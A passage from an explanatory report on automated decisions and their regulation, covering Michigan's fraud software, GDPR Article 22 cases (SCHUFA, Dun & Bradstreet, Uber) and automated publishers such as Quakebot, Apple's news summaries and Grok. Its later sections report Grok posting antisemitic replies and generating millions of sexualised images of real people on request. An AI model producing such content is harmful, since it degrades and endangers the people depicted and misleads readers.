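Appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7 per cent. The other 93 per cent went unchallenged until the state reviewed them and reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent. An agency that treated the lack of appeals as evidence of accuracy would have concluded that MiDAS was working well. This is also the best reason to doubt that most of the platform decisions users leave unchallenged are correct, although people have much more reason to contest a fraud penalty than a deleted comment.

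The agency had little financial reason to look for errors, because wrongful findings brought in money and correcting them took staff time and required refunds. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a state fund, and Michigan Public reported that these had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Some of the accused had presumably committed fraud, and the figures don't prove that anyone kept the system running for the money.

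During the review, the state shifted the burden of proof, so missing payslips counted against the agency instead of the claimant. Reviewers cancelled any finding that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. This change accounts for most of the reversals in the cases with staff involvement. Many of these findings were reversed without anyone having established what the claimant actually earned.

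Claimants usually know more about their own work than any official does, so an agency that had to prove every detail without their help would let some fraud go unpunished. That is a reasonable objection to putting the whole burden of proof on an agency, but an agency can ask claimants for information before it decides. In 15 per cent of the reversals by May 2017, the agency had contacted the claimant and obtained new facts. Those people might have avoided the accusation if the agency had contacted them at the start. In 7.5 per cent, the agency had received the relevant information after its decision but did not consider it until the review.

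The state stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and promised refunds of more than $20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a lawsuit by some of the people the state had accused, as Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, partly because a 2019 Supreme Court decision had reduced the number who could claim, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

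## The legal right to a human decision

Michigan let software accuse people of fraud and left it to them to object. In the EU, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that seriously affects them. A decision is solely automated if an organisation makes it without meaningful human involvement. The rule applies to banks, employers and benefits offices as well as online platforms.

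The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that people have to claim. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, the court held that an organisation can break the rule even if nobody affected has invoked it. This matters because people often don't know that software decided their case.

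### The test in Article 22

The rule works as a series of five questions.

1. Is there a decision? The GDPR doesn't define the word. The CJEU reads it broadly enough to include a measure such as an automatic refusal, and even the calculation of a score.
2. Is the decision solely automated? A person somewhere in the process may not be enough. The National Law Review, a legal news site, warns that a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to count.
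3. Does it have legal effects, or affect the person in a similarly significant way? The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.
4. Does an exception apply? There are three. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent.
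5. Are the safeguards in place? At a minimum, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, put their side of the story and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. If all three answers are yes, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under an exception and comes with the safeguards.

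In the case of the woman whose payment app locked her account, the lock was a decision that no employee saw. A ten-minute lock probably wouldn't have affected her significantly, but one long enough to make her miss the rent probably would have. The company would then argue that automatic locks are necessary for its contract with her, because it can't offer a safe payment service without them and has too many to approve by hand. If a regulator accepted that argument, the company would still have to give her access to a person who could lift the lock.

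So Article 22 might not have prevented the lock. Where an exception applies, she has a right to human review only after the decision, and she has to ask for it.

Article 22 mostly does not cover ranked feeds, since leaving out one post rarely has a significant effect on anyone. According to PPC Land, the same test generally excludes software that chooses which advert a person sees, but Article 22 may cover software that suspends an account or decides who is eligible for a service.

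### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

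The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw that she might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it scored her. The lender would have to explain the score, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision.

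The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders draw "strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score had a determining role. Treating it as mere preparation would have let everyone involved avoid Article 22.

The CJEU's reasoning depends heavily on that finding of fact. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 could cover a refusal of credit. The doubtful step was calling the score itself a decision, and for that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks did.

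Oddly, this means the same score can count as a decision at one bank but not at another. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, while another asks the same 100 people for payslips and lends to 40 of them. SCHUFA sends both banks the same score for each applicant. It has made a decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's, and it may not know how either bank uses its scores.

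The ruling is still an improvement for people like OQ. Even if an employee at the first bank signed every refusal, SCHUFA's score would remain within Article 22, because the CJEU looked at what determined the outcome. That is a better guide to who made the decision than a signature.

The SCHUFA judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to establish whether national law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

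Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other automated checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated credit indicators unlawful. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their sites.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

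A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The CJEU addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment of her credit. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to a Vienna court that later took up the case, it had also given her information suggesting that her credit was good, although its actual assessment had found the opposite. CK asked the city authorities to enforce the ruling, but they decided that the agency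 had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing further.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores from the same formula to check hers against. The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but that a company can't satisfy it by handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

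The judges suggested that one acceptable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill. If she has never left a bill unpaid, she would then know to contest that record.

The same kind of explanation would have helped claimants in Michigan to see that the software had averaged their wages.

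Explanations of this kind work less well for large learned models. Dozens of small changes might each have changed the result, and the company chooses which to mention. It could truthfully tell an applicant that a longer employment history would have helped, but leave out that a different postcode would have helped more. The CJEU held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain, but it did not set a method for choosing among several true explanations.

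Companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. National law can't settle that question in the company's favour in advance, as an Austrian provision did.

The CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was entitled to an explanation. The case has helped other people a good deal, but few customers would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract.

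### The Uber case

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that applied Article 22 to decisions that affected people's livelihoods. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The case covers 2018 to 2022. According to the Dutch authority, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, if the ratings stayed low, removed them permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

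The case began in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, collected complaints from 171 drivers and submitted them to the CNIL in 2020. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and the CNIL assisted. The same complaints had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for transferring their data to the United States.

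The authority made its decision on 17 August and announced it on 21 August. It fined Uber for breaking the prohibition in Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says Uber has since stopped both violations.

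Most of the five questions have fairly clear answers here. A suspension is a decision, and it has a significant effect because a driver who can't accept trips loses income. The dispute is mainly about whether the decisions were solely automated.

Uber disputes the authority's most serious point. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and did not permanently remove drivers suspected of fraud without human review. It said temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The company also said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026).

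DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reported a weaker denial, in which Uber said it no longer removed drivers permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. Both versions of the denial are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference proves little, but whether Uber once removed drivers this way is likely to be important on appeal.

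Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year out of five and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives an absurd €6.5 million or so per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

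The small number also counts against Uber. If one employee had spent an hour on each of those 126 cases, the work would have taken about three weeks in a year. It is hard to argue that a company of Uber's size needed to leave such decisions to software alone, so the contract exception looks weak for permanent removals. It is stronger for a short suspension while a suspected fraud is in progress.

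The size of the fine depends more on Uber's revenue than on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's turnover for 2025 at about €44.5 billion, which makes the maximum roughly €1.78 billion and the actual fine about 1.85 per cent of turnover.

Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had issued a final ruling. Companies often challenge large GDPR fines in court. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

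The drivers get nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver suspended in 2018 had waited eight years by the time the authority announced its decision.

### What the AI Act adds

A company that wants to avoid Article 22 could have a person approve whatever the software proposes. The Dutch authority tried to prevent this in draft guidance opened for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's description of the draft, the people who assess an automated result must have real authority to overrule it, and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

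The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which in employment can include systems for recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation and discipline. According to the National Law Review, a system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, so having a person sign off doesn't remove the requirements. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand and question its output, and to disregard, override or reverse it.

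In other ways the AI Act is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies equally to a learned model and a simple rule that suspends any driver with an average rating below 4.5. The Act's human oversight duty concerns how a company designs and runs a high-risk system, and does not in itself prohibit the company from letting the system decide.

The duties for these systems have not started yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), they were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, and negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI part in May 2026. The duties for systems used in employment now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Until then, workers who want to challenge an automated decision will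 have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Proposals to relax the rule

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The text would have made explicit that a company may let software decide alone even if a human could have made the same decision. PPC Land observes that under that text, Uber could have relied on the contract exception in its case without having to show that employees couldn't do the work.

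EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, similarly warned that the proposal would make automated decisions easier, to the disadvantage of the people they affect.

National governments seem to have been unconvinced too. They negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose presidency circulated a compromise draft on 20 February 2026. That text appears to omit the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft was not a final position, and this half of the package moved more slowly than the half on AI. By June the two halves had "diverged sharply", in the words of Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

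The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the rule. It kept the GDPR in national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* sets these beside the EU text. An organisation can now generally take solely automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

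Under such a law, a taxi platform could let software suspend drivers without first showing that this was necessary for the contract. The platform could still break the law by failing to explain the suspension or by offering an appeal that nobody reads. Uber might therefore have broken the British rules as well, since the Dutch authority found that it had given drivers too little information.

Other countries are also choosing rules that let software act before a human reviews the decision. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted a rule in 2026 requiring that people be able to contest automated decisions with a human who can reverse them. In the United States, the proposed SECURE Data Act would require companies to disclose profiling that drives decisions on healthcare, housing or employment, and to let people opt out.

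### A ban with exceptions or a right to contest

Software can act faster than human reviewers and handle more cases. If a payment company waits for an analyst to review a suspicious transfer, a thief may empty the account in the meantime. Human decisions can also be poor, as the Michigan cases that went to an investigator showed. A ban on solely automated decisions can encourage companies to hire people just to click "approve", which adds cost and delay and may not catch many errors.

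However, a right to contest helps only those who use it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Few of the people Michigan accused appealed. Those who do object often have to do so just after losing the income that would have paid for a lawyer.

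Requiring a company to review a case before acting also gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers, because any delay holds up the company. If the company can act first, a driver is out of work until somebody reads the appeal, and the company loses little by being slow.

Another advantage of a prohibition is that a regulator can enforce it for everyone. The complaint from 171 French drivers led to a decision about Uber's practices across Europe. But this only helps if regulators act, and they seldom impose fines. PPC Land cites European Data Protection Board figures showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023. A ban that isn't enforced may protect people less than an appeal that works.

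The ban with exceptions seems right for decisions that end someone's work, refuse their benefits or accuse them of fraud. Such decisions do lasting harm and are often few enough for a person to examine properly. For a short protective measure, such as an account lock or a suspension during a suspected fraud, it makes more sense to let the software act but limit how long the measure can last without a human decision.

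Such a limit need not be expensive. Suppose that nine in ten of the payment company's 10,000 daily locks end within an hour because the customer confirms the login with a code. Analysts would then have to review the remaining 1,000, including those where the customer never complained. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day, the work of roughly ten full-time employees.

Article 22 contains no such time limit, but its contract exception can lead to a similar result. A company can plausibly claim that software must be able to lock an account at two in the morning without human approval, but it can't easily justify having software decide weeks later whether the customer gets the account back. The Commission's proposed wording would have weakened this distinction by allowing a company to automate both decisions even if an analyst was available to make the second.

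## Programs that publish without an editor

Software now publishes news alerts, summaries and replies on social media that no editor has read, and its errors can harm both the readers and the people it describes. Article 22 protects people when an organisation decides something about them, so it does little about a false headline, which can mislead thousands of readers even though no one has made a decision about them.

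### Five steps from trigger to publication

The earthquake alert on the woman's phone came from a simple program of this kind, which works in five steps.

1. Trigger: a message arrives from a seismological agency, reporting an earthquake above a set size.
2. Source data: the program reads the magnitude, place and time from the message.
3. Text generation: it puts these into a prepared sentence.
4. Checks: it may test whether the result makes sense, for example whether the date is today's.
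5. Publication: it sends the text to a website, a social media account or people's phones.

Each step can fail. A trigger can go off when nothing has happened, the data can be wrong, and the generation step can distort correct data. If the checks miss an error, publication may spread it to places a correction never reaches. Automatic checks catch only the kinds of error their designers thought of, while an editor at the fourth step could catch many others.

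### An earthquake from 1925

Quakebot is a program that writes stories for the Los Angeles Times whenever the US Geological Survey (USGS) reports an earthquake above a certain size. According to TheWrap's *Fake California earthquake alert sends Twitter into a tizzy* (2017), the USGS sent out an alert at about 4:51 p.m. on 21 June 2017 for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had happened near Santa Barbara in 1925. Quakebot wrote it up, and an automated tweet announced it.

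Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) traces the error to a correction in the USGS database. A seismologist had told the agency that the database gave the wrong location for the 1925 earthquake. When researchers at Caltech corrected the entry, the alert software treated the correction as a new event. Quakebot then filled in its template as designed, using the false information.

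The USGS announced the mistake on Twitter shortly afterwards and posted a fuller statement within half an hour, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). Subscribers received a correction by email about an hour after the first email. The Los Angeles Times deleted its tweet, but other automated accounts had already repeated the alert, as socalTECH's *No, Santa Barbara Did Not Have A Massive 6.8 Earthquake On Wednesday* (2017) reported.

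Checking the date would have stopped the false earthquake report. The alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, and *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017) says that few news organisations reacted to it for that reason. A program can make the same check in one line of code. The program that published the report could also have checked the USGS website, where the earthquake never appeared, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017).

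The alert emails included a warning that no seismologist had reviewed them. A journalist who reads the warning can call to check, but it has no effect on a program unless someone has written a rule for it.

False alarms from the alert service were fairly common but rarely involved such large earthquakes or such populated areas, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. A newsroom could therefore publish small earthquakes automatically and hold large ones for an editor. Readers most urgently want to know about large earthquakes, so the hold would have to be short, but even two minutes would be enough to notice the wrong year.

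### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's phones used a language model to condense several news notifications into one short summary, and the model introduced an error even though the source data was right. In December 2024, some users received a summary with the BBC's logo and the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

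Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false summaries under the BBC's name. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The feature also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", according to Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models.

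The Netanyahu error shows that a summary can be wrong even when every word in it has some basis in the original. A warrant orders an arrest, and the shortened sentence lost the difference between ordering an arrest and making one. A template can't make this mistake because it doesn't rephrase anything.

The BBC complained in December. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* says that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this did not go far enough, and by 16 January, nearly five weeks after the Mangione summary, Apple had decided to suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps.

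Willison concluded that summarising headlines with a language model and no human review was irresponsible. But it is hard to see how anyone could have reviewed the summaries. He understood that each phone produced its own, using a small model on the device. If so, neither Apple nor the BBC would normally see the text. There would also be many combinations to check. If a newspaper sends 20 alerts in a day and a phone condenses any three of them, there are 1,140 possible sets.

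A publisher could easily have an editor write a short version of each headline for phones to display unchanged. This would lose the condensed overview that Apple's feature was meant to provide, but it would put a person back in charge of every sentence under the publisher's name.

### A general model in a narrow job

The Grok account on X uses a general-purpose language model for a narrow job. Users tag @grok in a post, and the program publishes a reply, often to check a claim or explain a news story. The model can write about almost anything in almost any style, but xAI narrows it to this job mainly with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the software adds to each request.

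At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok accidentally restored some outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to xAI, these instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok's account then praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

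The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies. X deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared, amid growing outrage, so users probably noticed before anyone with the authority to stop the program did. xAI apologised on 12 July, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

xAI had already had warnings. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes two earlier incidents in 2025 in which staff changed Grok's instructions and X users were the first to spot the result. After the second, xAI promised to monitor Grok constantly and to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt. The July change came through an ordinary software update, which a rule about unauthorised employees would not have caught. The promise of constant monitoring should have helped, but 16 hours is a long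 time on a platform where posts spread in minutes.

A general model can fail in more ways than a template program, partly because it can produce more kinds of output. Quakebot can get a magnitude, a place or a time wrong, but it can't insult anybody, and an engineer can read its template and know every kind of sentence it will publish. Grok can publish any text its model can produce, and testers can try only a sample of that. A small change to a general model's instructions can also affect every reply at once. PolitiFact quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, as saying that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

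Quakebot and Grok also differ in where their input comes from. Quakebot takes its data from one agency, while anyone on X can write part of what Grok receives. After the July posts, Elon Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". To prevent every bad reply, a designer has to anticipate both the model's behavior and what several million strangers will write, including those trying to provoke one.

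xAI could have limited the account to, say, quoting from a list of sources. It would have been less entertaining and less useful, and few people would have needed an apology.

### Images that the program should have refused to make

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit images on the platform, including images other people had posted, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*. Users began asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok did what users requested, and the limits on requests were missing or too weak. The failure did not involve outdated instructions or bad data.

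Computer Weekly describes a study by the research organisation AI Forensics, based on 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The study found that 53 per cent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of these people appeared to be women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced and posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* puts this at roughly 190 images a minute, which is about 11,400 an hour. Canada's privacy commissioner reported a lower rate of more than 6,000 an hour at one point, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The two may have counted different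 things, and neither figure is a count of illegal images. Still, either rate is far beyond what victims could report one by one.

The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X in early January and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, about three weeks after the first images, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

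IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that Grok's image tools were first restricted to paying subscribers. In mid-January, xAI announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures were illegal. But in February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

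A large company could afford human review. If software first picked out the sexualised images, checking 190 a minute at five seconds each would take about 16 reviewers at any time, or nearly 50 across three shifts. But a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether the woman in it agreed, and software that can pick out such images can also block them. X most needed a smaller action set that excluded undressing real people. This would have restricted users who wanted to edit pictures of themselves, but that seems a minor loss.

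*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that the privacy assessment for the image tool was not ready until March 2026, eight months after launch.

### Speed and the cost of noticing late

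The number of bad items a program publishes depends on how fast it publishes, what share of its output is bad, and how long someone takes to stop it. The four cases differ widely on these measures.

| Case | Step that failed | Who noticed | Time to correction | Known bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quakebot, June 2017 | Source data | The USGS | Minutes for a tweet, about an hour for an email | One earthquake |
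| Apple summaries, December 2024 | Text generation | The BBC and other journalists | Nearly five weeks | A handful of public examples |
| Grok replies, July 2025 | Instructions | Probably X users | 16 hours | No published total |
| Grok images, December 2025 | Limits on requests | Users and researchers | About three weeks, and then only in part | An estimated 3 million in 11 days |

The total for Apple is probably too low, because it includes a false summary only if someone recognised it as false and took a screenshot. Most people who read that Mangione had shot himself had no reason to doubt it.

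Ordinary regulatory procedure is too slow for software like Grok. Regulators normally give a company a few days to explain itself, but at 190 images a minute, Grok could produce another 1.1 million in four days. To prevent harm and not only punish it, a regulator would need the power to order a temporary halt while the company prepares its answer. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok in January, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

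### Networks of automated accounts

All four programs belonged to known companies that could correct them, but many automated accounts hide both their owner and the fact that software runs them. A single operator can create thousands of these accounts, give each a name and a photograph, and have them all promote the same investment scheme.

Reliable totals are scarce because platforms hold the data and mostly publish what they have removed. Meta says that since 2025 it has removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres and more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. The remaining 8 per cent, nearly 13 million advertisements, stayed up long enough for someone to report them. The figures leave out the accounts and advertisements that Meta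 never found, so they can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

The European Commission takes a much less favourable view. In preliminary findings in December 2026, it said that millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared billions of times on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission also found Meta had no measures to detect fake accounts set up to post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Meta rejects the findings.

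Detection is difficult because the evidence is often in the group and not in any one account. Two hundred accounts that each post an unremarkable ten times a day are suspicious if they all link to the same unknown investment site within ten minutes, but a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Software can look for shared timing, wording or payment details, but a language model can word each post differently, and real people also act together, as when thousands of football fans post about the same goal in the same minute.

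Verification badges could help users tell people from programs, but only if someone checks who is behind each account. According to Pingen, the Commission fined X partly for selling its badge without meaningful identity checks. Without those checks, a scammer could buy a badge and appear genuine.

### Labelling duties and the ban on undressing tools

The EU's AI Act now requires labels for much of this material. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI) have had to carry a label. AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks so that software can detect it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Jarovsky (2026),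 in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties apply unevenly to the four cases. A template program like Quakebot may not count as AI at all. Apple's summaries probably would. Grok certainly does, but its account was never presented as a person's, so people who saw its posts about Hitler knew that a program had written them. A scam network has a strong incentive to ignore these duties, so they mostly affect operators who weren't hiding anything.

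The EU went further on sexualised images. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers pictures of people in bikinis, which were part of the Grok scandal. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

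Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Three member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act.

### Who answers for what a program publishes

Older laws already covered some of the harm from Grok, and Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new one. None of the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the DSA mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had still not decided its Grok case by early December 2026. Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't enforce the law where the content is plainly illegal, they have little chance with contested harms. That seems right, although a risk assessment can only indirectly stop a tool from undressing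 people, whereas the ban addresses the tool itself.

The law can leave a gap when it covers platforms but not the programs on them. Ofcom could investigate images on X but not their creation in the separate Grok app, because the UK's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. In October 2026, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was still deciding whether X had complied. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information without valid consent. He recommended suspending the image tool, but xAI refused, and he cannot order a suspension or impose a fine.

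In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, under consumer protection law. They allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, but here the company's own program made the images. The company could reply that each image began with a user's request, but that argument is weaker for the July posts, because xAI's own update changed what Grok wrote.

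Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has brought her own case over sexualised images of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious AI material can't breach a person's privacy. Under a different law, the Canadian commissioner took nearly the opposite view and treated a deepfake as personal information whether or not it is accurate. His view fits the harm better, because if a woman's colleagues have all seen such a picture, their knowing it is fake does little to help her.

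### Whether a label helps once an error has spread

A label identifies where an item came from but not whether it is true, so at best it makes readers more careful about believing it. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple tried labels in January 2025, in test software that displayed AI-generated summaries in italics with a warning that they might contain mistakes. The same software switched off news summaries. Readers who are warned that a summary might be wrong still have to open the article to check, so the summary saves them no time.

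Labels do even less for someone in a fake image. When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about the content, was not nearly enough, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). Removal can also be slow. Virginia alleges that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children identified in the campaign group's study were still publicly accessible on X at least a week later.

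After an error, machine-readable marks could be more useful than visible labels. If a mark identifies the program that produced an image, platforms could search for copies and take them down together. This works only if the mark is intact, and a screenshot or deliberate edit may remove it.

When a program publishes false text, the difficulty is getting the correction to the people who read it. The USGS emailed its correction to the same subscribers who were sent the false alert, so it had a good chance of reaching everyone who needed it. On social media, the publisher has no such list. A feed ranked by predicted reactions may show a shocking error to 100,000 people and the dull correction to 20,000, many of whom never saw the error. Deleting the post keeps new readers from seeing it but doesn't correct what earlier readers believe.

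Publishers could fix part of this cheaply. A program that sends an alert to phones can record which phones received it and send them the correction with the same prominence. The correction would not undo a panic or restore anyone's privacy, but it would reach people who read the original alert and had no reason to look for a correction.

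## Robots in streets and on pavements

Nobody can undo a collision the way a publisher can correct a false headline, so a driverless taxi has to get most of its actions right the first time. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the leading US service. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Most of the good evidence on driverless vehicles comes from Waymo's record.

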